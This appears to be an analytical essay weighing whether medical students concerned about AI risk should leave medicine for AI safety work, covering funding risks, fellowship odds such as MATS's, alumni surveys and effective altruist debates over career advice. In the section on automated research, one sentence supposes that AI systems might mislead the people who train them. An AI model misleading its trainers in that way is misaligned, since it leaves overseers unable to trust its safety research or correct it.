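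His fear is reasonable, but the plan is far too slow for someone worried about AI. He expected to start contributing in 2029 with a computing degree alone, and only after 2033 if he finished medicine. Ten years of practice would take him to about 2043, five years after the median date in Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI. If he finished medicine at all, he would do better to practise for a year or two, use the savings to try research, and return to the clinic if that failed.

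**The collapse of FTX** showed how quickly someone might need such insurance. In July 2022, Carey had dismissed the danger of a general collapse in funding, citing $50,000 fellowships for interested teenagers as a sign of how much money there was. He thought medical students no longer had any excuse not to seek a grant to leave. FTX's Future Fund had been making grants since that February and had committed about $160 million by the autumn. In November its staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, paused most new longtermist commitments while it raised its standard for funding. Some recipients had to return money they had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

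Most of the movement's wealth survived, but a student who had left medical school that summer on the promise of a Future Fund grant could have had no income by Christmas. She would have been applying to the remaining funders as they became more selective, competing with others who had lost grants. A medical licence would have been very useful to her that winter. A year's leave of absence or six months' savings would also have helped, and either would have required much less of her than getting a licence.

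By 2026, AI safety work might receive far more money than FTX had provided. In an essay that January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. They have not promised all of this money to AI safety, and much of its value depends on Anthropic's share price. If AI companies lost most of their value, donations would fall and the companies would hire fewer people. A former medical student whose income depends on donations or an AI company therefore still has reason to want another source of income.

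### What a licence is worth if AI changes the profession

A medical licence is good insurance only while people still need doctors. The law protects some of their work. In Britain only a registered doctor with a licence can prescribe prescription-only medicines as a doctor, and some official certificates also require one, according to the GMC's *FAQs about giving up your registration*. An AI system might work out the right drug, but a person with the legal authority to prescribe it would still have to sign. The law doesn't protect the number of doctors a hospital needs, though. If each doctor could safely approve three times as many decisions, a hospital might hire fewer of them or treat more patients.

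Predictions that AI would soon replace doctors have failed before. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because computers would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists, and the country offered a record number of radiology training places. Radiologists do more than read scans, and when scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them.

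American lawyers have also been in demand. The National Association for Law Placement reported that just over 93 per cent of the 2024 law graduates it could trace had jobs ten months after graduating, a record. But law may be more exposed to AI than medicine, because junior lawyers spend much of their time reading and drafting documents, and a client doesn't need a licence to use AI for that. Neither profession's recent hiring is much of a guide to the job market of 2032, when a medical student who started in 2026 would graduate, because today's AI systems are far more capable than those employers had when they hired the class of 2024.

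The licence is also worth least if AI advances quickly, which is the scenario these students worry about most. If AI can do nearly all professional work by 2030, a student who started in 2026 will not yet have her licence, and it may not bring her a secure income once she does. If progress is slow, she can use it for decades. Her estimate of its insurance value should therefore be based mainly on the slower scenarios.

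Many students are already changing course because of AI, though mostly to protect their own careers. In a 2025 Harvard poll cited in the Los Angeles Times' *College students are in search of ‘AI-proof’ majors*, about 70 per cent of American college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Scripps News reported a survey of 2,000 American students from June and July 2026, in which 22 per cent said they had changed their major or concentration because of worries about the job market, and 12 per cent had adjusted their career path. Superhuman, which sells AI software, commissioned the survey, and students worried about the job market aren't necessarily worried about AI. The survey roughly indicates how many students change course, but not how many leave a subject because they fear a catastrophe.

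Most of the students in the Los Angeles Times article are moving away from technical work or considering such a move. One switched from business analytics to marketing because she thought AI could easily automate the statistics and coding she was learning. A computer science graduate from the University of Chicago applied for about 50 jobs, mostly in software engineering, and got no interviews. He started a master's and found part-time work advising companies on AI. The article also cites a finding by the pollster Gallup that AI may affect students of healthcare and the natural sciences less.

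A medical student who leaves for a computing degree is therefore moving in the opposite direction from many of her contemporaries. She may have good reason, because she wants to reduce a danger rather than find a safe job. But if she can't get a job in AI safety, she will have to compete for the same software jobs as the graduate from Chicago, without the medical licence she could have had.

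## Moving into work on AI risk: routes, odds and results

Nearly half of the people at AI safety organisations do something other than technical research, so a medical student who can't program still has several kinds of work to choose from.

| Work | What people do | What someone without a computing degree needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Test AI systems, study what goes on inside them, develop ways to control them | Programming, machine learning, some mathematics and a finished project |
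| Policy | Draft rules, brief officials, study how governments could enforce limits | Knowledge of how a government works; for some posts, citizenship, security clearance or a law or policy degree |
| Operations | Hire staff, manage budgets, run offices and training programmes | Experience of running something |
| Communication | Write, make videos, deal with the press | Published work and an accurate understanding of AI |
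| Law | Work on liability, regulation and contracts | A legal training, preferably in the country whose rules matter |
| Economics | Study the effects of AI on jobs and power, evaluate policies | Skill with data and a record of research |
| Medicine and biology | Assess whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon | Knowledge of infection, often beyond what a medical degree teaches |

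Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that many organisations say they most lack operations staff, and that communication and policy also need people. Employers can recruit accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but someone who runs a training programme usually has to know AI safety well. Research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their projects, are also hard to find. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, so a senior doctor who has supervised many trainees might do the job better than a student who has just learned to program.

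Todd also said that preventing engineered pandemics mainly requires people who can build companies and do engineering, which further limits the value of medical knowledge in that field.

### Todd's plan for moving within months

In the same interview, Todd described a quick way to move into AI work. Someone making the move starts with eleven readings and a course from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches newcomers about AI safety. She then works out whether operations, communication and policy, or technical research suits her best. Next she asks people at organisations she would like to join how someone with her skills could help, and what she should do over the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. She applies widely for jobs and fellowships, and completes a piece of work to show employers.

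Todd thinks people can get into operations, communication or policy within a couple of months, even with no background in AI. Some people surely do, but that doesn't mean any particular student is likely to.

A medical student can do much of this without leaving her course. She can finish the readings in a few evenings and talk to ten people during a holiday.

The route through training programmes can take much longer than Todd's plan. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts dozens of programmes into four levels. The lowest level covers things anyone can start this week, such as a weekend research competition or a response to a government consultation. The other three, in ascending order, are introductory courses, research projects with a mentor, and the most competitive fellowships and placements. Someone who spent three months on each of these three, and waited a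 few months for the result of each application, would need well over a year.

The same grid lists many programmes for technical and policy researchers but only a handful for would-be journalists and operations managers, who have to rely more on personal contacts to get a first job. One reader objected that the grid puts part-time, unpaid programmes at the same level as full-time, paid ones. The difference matters to someone thinking of giving up a place at medical school, because she could do a part-time programme without leaving.

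### A small field with many applicants

In 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research. One person estimated these numbers by searching for organisations online and judging their staff size from their websites. He or she counted 10 people at a Berkeley centre, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. A Cambridge researcher thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people counted at his centre worked on relevant questions. The count also leaves out academics who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation, so the real total is probably higher.

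EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts yearly growth at 21 per cent for technical staff and 30 per cent for non-technical staff. At those rates, the field would have grown by about 280 people to roughly 1,400 by 2026.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people at a time with experienced researchers, is among the best-known ways into work on AI risk. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. It offered places to 126 of them, or 5.7 per cent, and put another 63 on a waiting list.

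| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 17 people in the policy row may have got in as technical researchers. So a medical student who picks policy because she can't program shouldn't expect better odds.

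Other programmes are at least as selective. Pivotal's research fellowship typically accepts about 3 per cent of applicants, and Pivotal says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* welcomes experienced professionals from neighbouring fields as well as people early in their careers, so it suits a lawyer or an economist.

There are no good public figures for applicants per job. Operations jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, yet employers complain that almost none are suitable. So a field can be short of staff even when most people who want to join it can't get in.

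### How MATS scores an applicant

MATS has published the formula it used in summer 2026 to score applicants for empirical research:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning makes up half of the technical score, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. Relevance is 1 for experience that directly matches the work, 0.85 for neighbouring experience and 0.6 for distant experience. Language models assigned the marks using written criteria. This stage removed about 60 per cent of the people who had passed the initial screening.

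In an invented example, a medical student with several publications gets 8 out of 10 for both research and soft skills, but only 2 for machine learning and software and 4 for mathematics. If MATS treats her research as distant, her score is about 4.4. A computing graduate with 6 for both research and soft skills, and about 7 for technical skills, gets about 6.4.

If the medical student studied machine learning until her mark rose from 2 to 6, her score would go up by 0.7. An AI project that made her research experience directly relevant would add 1.6, more than twice as much, although she would need some of that study to do the project.

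The scores are a poor guide to which fellows will do well. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows, depending on the cohort. A timed programming test strongly predicted who got in but didn't predict those ratings at all. This offers only limited encouragement to a medical student who did badly on the test, because mentors rated only people who got in, and a test that can't rank good programmers can still distinguish them from beginners.

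MATS also found that references from people at AI safety organisations were the most useful, and that applicants did worse when a detection tool flagged their text as AI-written. A student could therefore volunteer for a researcher before applying, and write the application herself.

### What a rejection tells an applicant

If every application had an independent 3.5 per cent chance of success, ten applications would give a student about a 30 per cent chance of at least one place. But applicants differ, so suppose a quarter of them are strong and have a 12 per cent chance each time, while the rest have a 0.7 per cent chance. The average is still about 3.5 per cent, but after ten applications a strong applicant has a 72 per cent chance of at least one place and a weak one has a 7 per cent chance.

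A student who doesn't know whether she is a strong candidate learns little from being rejected. Her chance of being strong starts at 25 per cent and falls to about 15 per cent after five rejections and about 9 per cent after ten. She would learn much more by finding out how close she came, but many programmes send the same letter to everyone they reject. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* drew on letters from more than twenty organisations and found only a few that told the strongest candidates they had nearly got in. Reaching an interview or a paid test is therefore much better evidence of her chances than the number of rejections.

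Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours applying to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on the programming test and 3 on a work test. MATS didn't offer yeedrag a place. Ten applications of that length would take more than five working weeks, though yeedrag found that answers written for MATS could be reused in other applications.

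Whether an application is worth a medical student's time depends on her odds. If she values her time at $25 an hour, a 22-hour application takes $550 worth of it. With a 5.7 per cent chance of success, the place must be worth about $9,600 to her to justify applying. MATS (2026) offered fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks that autumn, or about $11,500, as well as housing, meals and travel. The money alone would justify an application from an average applicant. If a medical student's chance is only 2 per cent, the place must be worth $27,500, so she would have to value the training and contacts too. MATS added a biosecurity track that autumn, where her chances might be better.

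### What fellows do afterwards

The most encouraging figures come from surveys of people who got in. Richards reported on a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered, 78 per cent said they were working on AI alignment or on methods of controlling AI. This included 49 per cent with a job or internship and 29 per cent doing independent research, which can be funded by a grant or savings.

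Only 46 per cent of the alumni answered, so the true share working in the field could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others did, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. The lower figure falls to about 23 per cent if only jobs and internships are counted. People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer, so the true share is likely to be below the 78 per cent found among respondents. MATS also disclosed that two alumni were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that builds a new model's basic abilities. Some people who worry about AI risk think such work makes matters worse.

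MATS (2026) published results from a later survey, answered by 123 alumni in 2025, but they are hard to use. In its table, which covers 106 people, about 95 per cent work at AI safety organisations and about 81 per cent at leading AI companies, so most of them would have to be in both groups. The summary below the table gives 50 to 80 per cent or more for safety organisations. MATS warns that the survey attracted its more successful alumni and treats the results as an upper limit.

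*Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, to avoid relying on alumni to respond. About 80 per cent seemed to be still working in AI safety. But people who leave the field may also remove the fellowship from their profile, and the researcher estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. The researcher extracted the data with AI tools, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and called the result preliminary. About 11 per cent of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so finishing one programme does not always lead to a job.

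Shorter courses seem to lead to fewer careers in AI safety. EA Crux Project reports that 37 per cent of BlueDot's 2022 participants work full-time in the field, citing BlueDot's own analysis. Some may already have worked in the field or been about to join it. Anthropic says that more than 40 per cent of the first group in its fellowship for safety researchers became full-time employees of the company. Anthropic chose the fellows and could offer them jobs itself, so its result is a poor guide to an ordinary applicant's prospects.

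None of these figures has a comparison group, and a programme that accepts one applicant in twenty often picks people who would have found a way into the field anyway. MATS could make a fairly good comparison by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, leaving out anyone who later got a place. People on the list were nearly as strong as those with offers, so a large difference between the two groups a few years later would show that the fellowship itself had helped.

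The shares also look too high to apply to everyone now entering the field. By one estimate, AI safety fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If 80 per cent of them found new jobs in AI safety, the field would more than double in a year, whereas it has been growing by a quarter a year. Part of the gap arises because some fellows attend more than one programme and others already have jobs, but many of the rest will probably have to look for work outside AI safety.

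Suppose a medical student prepares well and has a 20 per cent chance of getting into a good fellowship within a year. If between 36 and 80 per cent of fellows go on to relevant work, her chance by this route is roughly 7 to 16 per cent. In the earlier comparison with biosecurity, that is enough to justify switching if AI work is 30 times as important, but far too low if it is three times as important. She might also find a job without a fellowship, which would improve her odds, but nobody has measured by how much.

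### High Impact Medicine's participants

Surveys at the end of a course produce even higher numbers, because they count much smaller effects than a change of career. High Impact Medicine surveyed people who had finished its first reading programme. Of the 42 who answered, 90 per cent said the programme had a moderate or major effect on their knowledge of high-impact opportunities related to medicine. The figure was 83 per cent for how they thought about their careers and 64 per cent for their donation habits.

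Another 12 participants didn't answer. If the programme had no such effect on any of them, the share falls from 90 per cent to 70. That is still a good result for a reading group, but people who learn about opportunities may not take one. At that point, the group had 100 to 120 members and knew of at least three, or about 3 per cent, who had changed career direction because of it.

By late 2023, High Impact Medicine had reached more than 500 doctors and students through its programmes. It could identify four career changes among them, a rate of less than 1 per cent. The true number may be higher, because medical students can take years to act on a new plan and the group may not hear about every change. Everyone it had helped to change career had taken part in both the reading programme and individual conversations, and the group thought the conversations had been particularly important. It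 also acknowledged that it was hard to tell what had caused a change, because people used several of its services.

The programme covered medicine, global health and biosecurity as well as AI, so even a confirmed career change is weak evidence of a move into AI safety.

### People who moved and people who didn't

Valerio, a fourth-year Italian medical student, discovered interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, through effective altruism. He had wanted to study the brain but came to think interpretability was closer to the science he dreamed of. He had no experience in programming or advanced mathematics, and asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether he could realistically move into the field after graduating in two years.

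Someone who had left medicine for AI told Valerio that the move was possible and that he should make it sooner rather than later. The adviser said he would probably not end up at a leading AI company or become a professor of computing. He would have a better chance at a start-up applying AI to medicine, or in a job close to research, such as research management or policy advice. The adviser also thought that his late start would matter less over time, and that he might eventually reach 90 per cent of the ability he would have had if he had started earlier.

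Valerio had also considered a doctorate in computational neuroscience as a route into AI risk work. The former medic thought it was too far from what Valerio already knew, and suggested studying the interpretability of AI systems that make medical decisions. Valerio could try to replicate a published study, then offer to help one of the few professors in that area. This is a good way to test his ability without leaving medical school. But a start-up that uses AI to read scans would do little to prevent a catastrophe. If reducing AI risk is his main aim, the most likely outcome could be a successful career that doesn't achieve it.

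Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because of AI risk. She later told Forbes she was worried that she might not live to graduate because of AGI. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, which draws on the Forbes story, reports that she became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has no plans to return. She found a job in communication without finishing a degree, which is encouraging for a student who doesn't want to retrain as a researcher.

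The Harvard graduate in the same story, Nikola Jurković, argued that if AI is going to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, every year at college shortens that career by a year. This is a reason to start earning sooner and is unrelated to preventing a disaster. 24sata's *Strah od 'superinteligentne' AI tjera studente Harvarda i MIT-a da napuste faks*, a Croatian summary of the Forbes story, also separates students who fear AI itself from those who fear it will take their jobs before they start. Students in either group may leave university, but only those who fear AI itself necessarily need a job that reduces the danger.

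The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years, because problems such as invented facts and faulty reasoning remained unsolved. If he is right, Blair had time to finish her degree. She could still have been right to leave if the job taught her more than the rest of the degree would have.

Moving into AI safety can be slow even for experienced people. One consultant who took a career break to try had worked for more than 14 years in project management and education, which gave him a much stronger background in operations than almost any medical student has. He spent about 40 per cent of his time on applications and work tests, and the rest on meeting people, studying and unpaid consulting. After more than 100 individual conversations and at least six conferences, he was still looking for a role.

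Stories like Blair's are a misleading guide to the odds because of survivorship bias. People who succeed give interviews and advice, while people who fail usually go back to ordinary work and say nothing about it. In his criticism of High Impact Medicine, Gregory Lewis named ten former doctors who he thought were having many times the impact of colleagues who had stayed in the clinic. His list doesn't show how many doctors had tried to make such a move. Ten successes would be a success rate of 50 per cent if 20 had tried, but only 2 per cent if 500 had.

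The former medic who advised Valerio didn't know of anyone who had returned to medicine from effective altruism or AI safety work. Doctors who tried such work for a year and went back to a hospital would be the people an AI safety professional was least likely to meet, though it is also possible that nobody needs to return.

There are some accounts of failure, mostly brief. One data engineer who came to effective altruism online decided that working in the movement wasn't realistic. He moved to work he liked better, and advised people who wouldn't get into an elite university or a top technology company to be wary of seeking a job in the movement. This advice is too discouraging as a general rule, because hiring is partly chance and some jobs need unusual backgrounds, but it is useful to someone about to give up a training place she can't get back.

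### Newcomers when AI does more of the research

Junior researchers have traditionally started by writing code, running experiments and summarising papers. AI now does much of this work well. Todd reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Todd thinks each leading company could then run the equivalent of about ten million researchers. One more junior researcher would add almost nothing to that, unless she did work that AI couldn't do or that people were unwilling to leave to it.

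Until then, AI will do part of each project, and people will do the rest. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work without using any of people's time, each person can complete 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as much. Output per person doubles if AI does half the work, and grows tenfold if it does 90 per cent. Radiologists, for example, spend about a third of their time analysing images, so Todd thinks AI raises their overall productivity by only 20 or 30 per cent.

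Beginners may not share in the gain. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of junior work and 20 hours from a senior researcher, and AI takes over 90 of the junior hours. Each project still needs 20 senior hours, so a field with a fixed number of senior researchers could complete no more projects than before, and would need only a tenth as much junior work. If checking the AI's work took the senior researcher another ten hours, the field would complete fewer projects.

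AI safety is already short of senior researchers, and many organisations want recruits who can work with little supervision. Automation probably strengthens that preference. If a medical student spends three years on a computing degree, employers could have stopped needing people at her level by the time she graduates.

Reducing the labor that research takes can also create jobs. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, but banks opened so many more branches that the number of tellers rose for twenty years. Todd says METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter, so finishing them would take roughly four to seven and a half years. If AI doubled METR's speed, METR would still have years of work waiting and could use more people to lead projects. Beginners would benefit only if they could quickly learn to lead projects.

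Research on alignment may also be harder to automate than other AI research, because no test as simple as running a program can show whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. Ramez Naam's data from OpenAI and Google showed AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied, which also gives some reason to expect a long period in which people still direct research. And if AI systems might mislead the people who train them, someone has to check the safety research those systems produce.

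AI tools make it easier for a former medical student to start work on AI risk because she can get working code for an experiment without years of practice, but so can everyone she competes with. Her advantage is in subjects where she can judge an AI system's claims herself. She may notice when it makes a false claim about how an infection spreads, which is useful in biosecurity. She would need years of study to notice a false claim about what happens inside a neural network, and AI may be better at that too by then.

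## How strongly a community should urge people to switch

Most people who apply for AI safety fellowships don't get a place, so anyone who urges a medical student to leave her course is asking her to take a large risk. Effective altruists disagree about whether to urge her to leave and how blunt to be.

### The dispute over "EAs should"

William MacAskill defines effective altruism as two projects, working out how to do the most good and putting the answers into practice. His definition includes no claims about what people ought to do. Manheim (2021) complained in *The Folly of EAs Should* that many members talked as though they already had the correct answers for other people, including whether anyone should be a doctor.

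Manheim's objection was mostly strategic. Environmentalists don't generally believe that doctors have wasted their careers by saving lives one at a time, and their movement has attracted people of all ages. Effective altruism has attracted few people with established careers, and Manheim thought this was partly because its members made such people feel useless. He also warned that a movement that pushes everyone towards a narrow set of skills will end up with only those skills. He might have done a doctorate in economics if he had followed effective altruism's advice, but he chose public policy, and effective altruist organisations became more interested in policy just as he was graduating.

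John Halstead, a researcher in the movement, replied that people who want to do the most good have to say that some choices do more good than others. He thought a movement that couldn't tell its members not to donate to the local opera house would have nothing distinctive left. He accepted that members are sometimes overconfident or off-putting, but called this a much weaker complaint. Manheim largely agreed and said he had never meant to forbid the word "should".

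A related post, *EA should taboo "EA should"*, recommends qualifying "should" statements with "more" or "at least some". "More medical students should consider leaving" is easier to defend than "medical students should leave".

The argument became more heated when it turned to doctors. One commenter, Khorton, said that "don't be a doctor" alienates people and is often bad advice. Khorton wrote that some naive members tell doctors with 25 years' experience to drop everything for technical AI safety research, when those doctors might do better in public health policy or by carrying on as they are.

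Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He wrote that doctors with "any decent shot" at AI safety research should probably leave medicine to try it. He knew of no reliable way to do a lot of good as a doctor. He also knew several people the advice had saved from a much less useful career, and nobody it had turned out badly for.

Another commenter replied that the claim depended heavily on what "any decent shot" meant, because the field is so hard to enter. By the earlier comparison with biosecurity, a decent shot could mean a 7 per cent chance of a useful role or a 67 per cent chance, depending on how much more important AI is. The commenter also feared that people go from the modest claim that AI safety researchers probably do much more good than doctors to telling every doctor they meet to quit.

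Habryka answered that his case against medicine didn't rest on AI alone, because 80,000 Hours had described many other careers that he thought were more promising. Once he took those into account, he changed "probably" to "very likely" and dropped the condition about a decent shot. This makes the advice to leave medicine more robust, because a doctor who can't get into AI safety might still do well in something else. It also changes the advice, because a student who leaves for whichever useful career suits her best may well end up in biosecurity, where her training could help.

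He also thought it rarely right to start medical school for the sake of impact, but said that for someone who has already qualified, medicine is probably the best way to earn a lot of money. That is fairly close to what Khorton had said about experienced doctors, if they donate much of what they earn.

### Why nobody seems to regret leaving

Habryka had named Ryan Carey and Gregory Lewis as doctors who were right to leave medicine. Another participant pointed out that Lewis works on biosecurity and argued that his medical degree helps him deal with British policymakers. Habryka hadn't thought the degree helped much, but he withdrew Lewis as an example for other reasons. He still knew of no former doctor in the community who regretted leaving.

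How much the lack of regrets shows depends partly on what "bad advice" means. One commenter said advice can be bad because it would do harm if people in general had to follow it, because it harms the people likely to follow it, or because hearing it does harm even if nobody follows it. The commenter thought the lack of regrets was strong evidence that the advice is good for those likely to follow it, and weaker evidence that it would be good for everyone. It is almost no evidence about the effect on people who took offence and never came back.

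People who regret switching may also leave the community, so their former friends never hear about it. Suppose ten doctors take the advice, and each has a 30 per cent chance of regretting it. If all ten stay in touch, the chance that the community hears of no regrets is only 3 per cent. If four out of five of those who regret it leave, that chance rises to 54 per cent. Hearing no complaints would then be unsurprising, even though the advice fails three people in ten on average.

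Habryka accepted that this effect was substantial but didn't think it hid every regret. He knew a good number of people who regretted pledging a share of their income, starting a doctorate in machine learning or going into policy. His reply has some force, because it shows that he does hear about regrets. But he admitted that effective altruists disagree more about those other pieces of advice, which probably makes it easier to stay in the community after regretting following them.

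The clearest example of harm in the thread involved a medical student who had read 80,000 Hours' early articles about medicine. The student had dreamed of being a doctor since childhood, had parents who would have been heartbroken by a change of plan, and wanted to support them financially later. The student still donated to charities the movement recommends, but was much less involved in the community for fear of being judged. The commenter who described the student thought they would almost certainly have done more good in operations or research. So the advice may have been correct, but the way it was presented still lost the movement a capable member.

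Habryka thought the reaction was irrelevant to whether the advice was good. He agreed that people should put some effort into presentation, but valued extra accuracy considerably more than extra tact. That priority is reasonable when an adviser knows whether a student should switch. An adviser who has just met her usually doesn't, because it depends on her abilities, her family and how much training she has left.

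### Candour and gradual persuasion

Lewis and High Impact Medicine had a similar argument about tone in 2022, and also disagreed over what medical training is worth. Lewis thought the group was playing down uncomfortable facts that doctors need in order to choose well. A doctor who comes away believing that a giving pledge does about as much good as leaving the clinic may stay when she would otherwise have left. He thought one such mistake by someone who could have done exceptional work might outweigh all the good the group had done so far.

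He didn't want to antagonise people for its own sake. Many doctors can't leave or don't want to, and he thought their donations were worth celebrating. But he also thought a doctor who insists on staying in the profession often gives up more than 90 per cent of her potential impact. He thought anyone advising her should tell her this plainly and help her find out whether she has to stay.

High Impact Medicine replied that a gentler approach would interest many more people at first. Its organisers expected a doctor who takes a small step, such as a giving pledge or a post in a poorer country, to become more likely to make a larger change later. Lewis's worry makes more sense if the small step instead leaves her feeling that she has done her share. The organisers also denied hiding anything. Participants in their programme read Lewis's articles, and the organisers talked to each of them individually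 afterwards. They thought very few had come away believing that all the options were equally good.

Psychologists study two persuasion techniques that are relevant here. In "foot in the door", someone asks for a small favour first and a larger one later. In "door in the face", they start with a large request they expect to be refused, then ask for something smaller. Lewis wrote that it was unclear which works better for doctors. High Impact Medicine cited its experience with participants but did not compare the two.

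Suppose a full change of career does 100 units of good and a smaller step does 1. Plain speaking is then worthwhile if it persuades one more doctor to change career, even if it puts off 99 others who would have taken the smaller step. If a change of career does only 5 units, plain speaking is a mistake once it puts off more than five of them. Lewis's hundredfold estimate therefore supports his preference for plain speaking as well as his career advice. High Impact Medicine values the smaller steps far more than he does, so it has more to lose by driving people away. But if the gentle approach also produces more full changes of career, it is better even by Lewis's estimate.

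A randomised trial could settle much of this. High Impact Medicine could give half its applicants a blunt introduction and the other half a gradual one, then follow both groups for several years. The researchers would have to trace people who dropped out after the first session, because otherwise the blunt version would look good only because the people it offended were missing from the results. They would also need to find out which jobs people moved into, since ten moves into jobs of little use could be worth less than one move into a useful job.

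Such a trial would need roughly 2,300 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance level, if 1 per cent changed career after the gradual version and 2 per cent after the blunt one. By late 2023, High Impact Medicine had reached little more than 500 people. A smaller trial could count job applications or conversations with people in other fields, but the group's surveys show that these are much more common than changes of career.

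Even without a trial, an adviser can be candid about how careers differ while remaining cautious about what would suit a particular person. He can tell a medical student that most of the best opportunities to do good are probably outside the clinic, but that he doesn't yet know whether one of them would suit her. Lewis would have little reason to call this evasive, and it needn't make a student who stays in medicine feel unwelcome.

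### The 80,000 Hours change of 2025

80,000 Hours (2025) announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. AI already topped its ranking of problems, but the organization's effort on AI had varied over time and between teams. It planned to learn more about the dangers, explain how people could reduce them, and connect its users with suitable jobs, and it wanted its staff to work faster.

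80,000 Hours gave three main reasons. AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people still had a chance to influence them. And it thought it was well placed to help more people do so.

Existing articles and podcasts on other problems stayed online, though 80,000 Hours warned that it might feature them less prominently. It continued to list jobs unrelated to AI on its job board, but set a higher bar for them, and it published its general career guide as a book as planned. It would produce very little new material on other subjects unless the work helped AI go better, as some work on pandemics could. A medical student could still read the old advice on biosecurity careers, but had less reason to expect updates on careers with no connection to AI.

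80,000 Hours later changed what it said about timing.

| Published | When advanced AI might arrive |
|---|---|
| Announcement on the Forum, March 2025 | AGI by 2030 is plausible |
| The announcement on its own website, as revised after January 2026 | AGI within the next decade is plausible |
| Strategy, May 2026 | AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work is likely by 2040, and may come much sooner |

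In a note on the revised page, 80,000 Hours says it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. It gives neither period a probability above 50 per cent. It chose the more conservative date of 2040 so that the strategy would stay accurate for longer, and asks readers not to treat that date as its current forecast.

The revision matters to a student who began a six-year medical degree in autumn 2026 and expects to graduate in late 2032. AGI by 2030 would arrive before she qualified, but AGI between 2030 and 2035 might arrive before or after. Someone who read only the Forum announcement would see a stronger reason to hurry than 80,000 Hours now gives.

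### Objections and replies

Rockwell, a commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement, found its new focus on AI valuable and even exciting, but was sad to lose an adviser that covered many problems. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years improving its advice and earning people's trust, and smaller organisations couldn't replace it quickly. Rockwell wanted it to keep at least a small version of the old service and start the AI work under another name. Rockwell argued that if transformative AI is only five years away, the world needs specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they agree about AI.

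A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and audience, and its current site didn't show how urgent it thought AI was. The staff member acknowledged that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience and could even reduce the organisation's impact on AI, but said that keeping the broad focus would have meant missing other audiences and failing to tell readers what the staff believed.

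Another commenter worried that newcomers may leave if the first page they see is about AI, since many people join effective altruism because they care about global poverty or animals and only later take an interest in AI. One member of staff agreed that this was a real loss, but thought the change was worth it overall. The head of the website guessed that the change would lead 80,000 Hours to bring slightly fewer people into the movement. She also pointed out that AI no longer seems abstract to most people, so it may put off fewer newcomers than it once did.

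The complaint about consultation came from BiologyTranslated (2025), who had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity with 80,000 Hours' help. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated accepted that the change might be right but objected that it came without warning, which gave other career advisers no time to prepare. BiologyTranslated had found biosecurity by browsing the website's long list of problems, and thought that newcomers to the AI-focused version would feel pressed to work on AI before they were ready to question it.

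One commenter questioned what a few months' notice would have achieved, apart from softening the shock. Another said the announcement only made an existing preference official, since the movement's most influential members had favoured AI for years and its introductory material steered readers the same way. This commenter preferred having the preference stated openly, because young people could see what 80,000 Hours wanted and judge it for themselves. BiologyTranslated found that partly convincing. It is a good point about honesty, but it doesn't help a student who wants individual advice on a career in pandemic policy. 80,000 Hours suggested Probably Good, which advises on a range of problems.

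One commenter proposed **a commitment to change back** to reassure people who work on other problems. 80,000 Hours would promise to return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if AI systems failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The announcement already mentioned plans to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. Staff accepted that their reputation would suffer if AI progress stalled, though one remarked that a stall would at least be better for the world.

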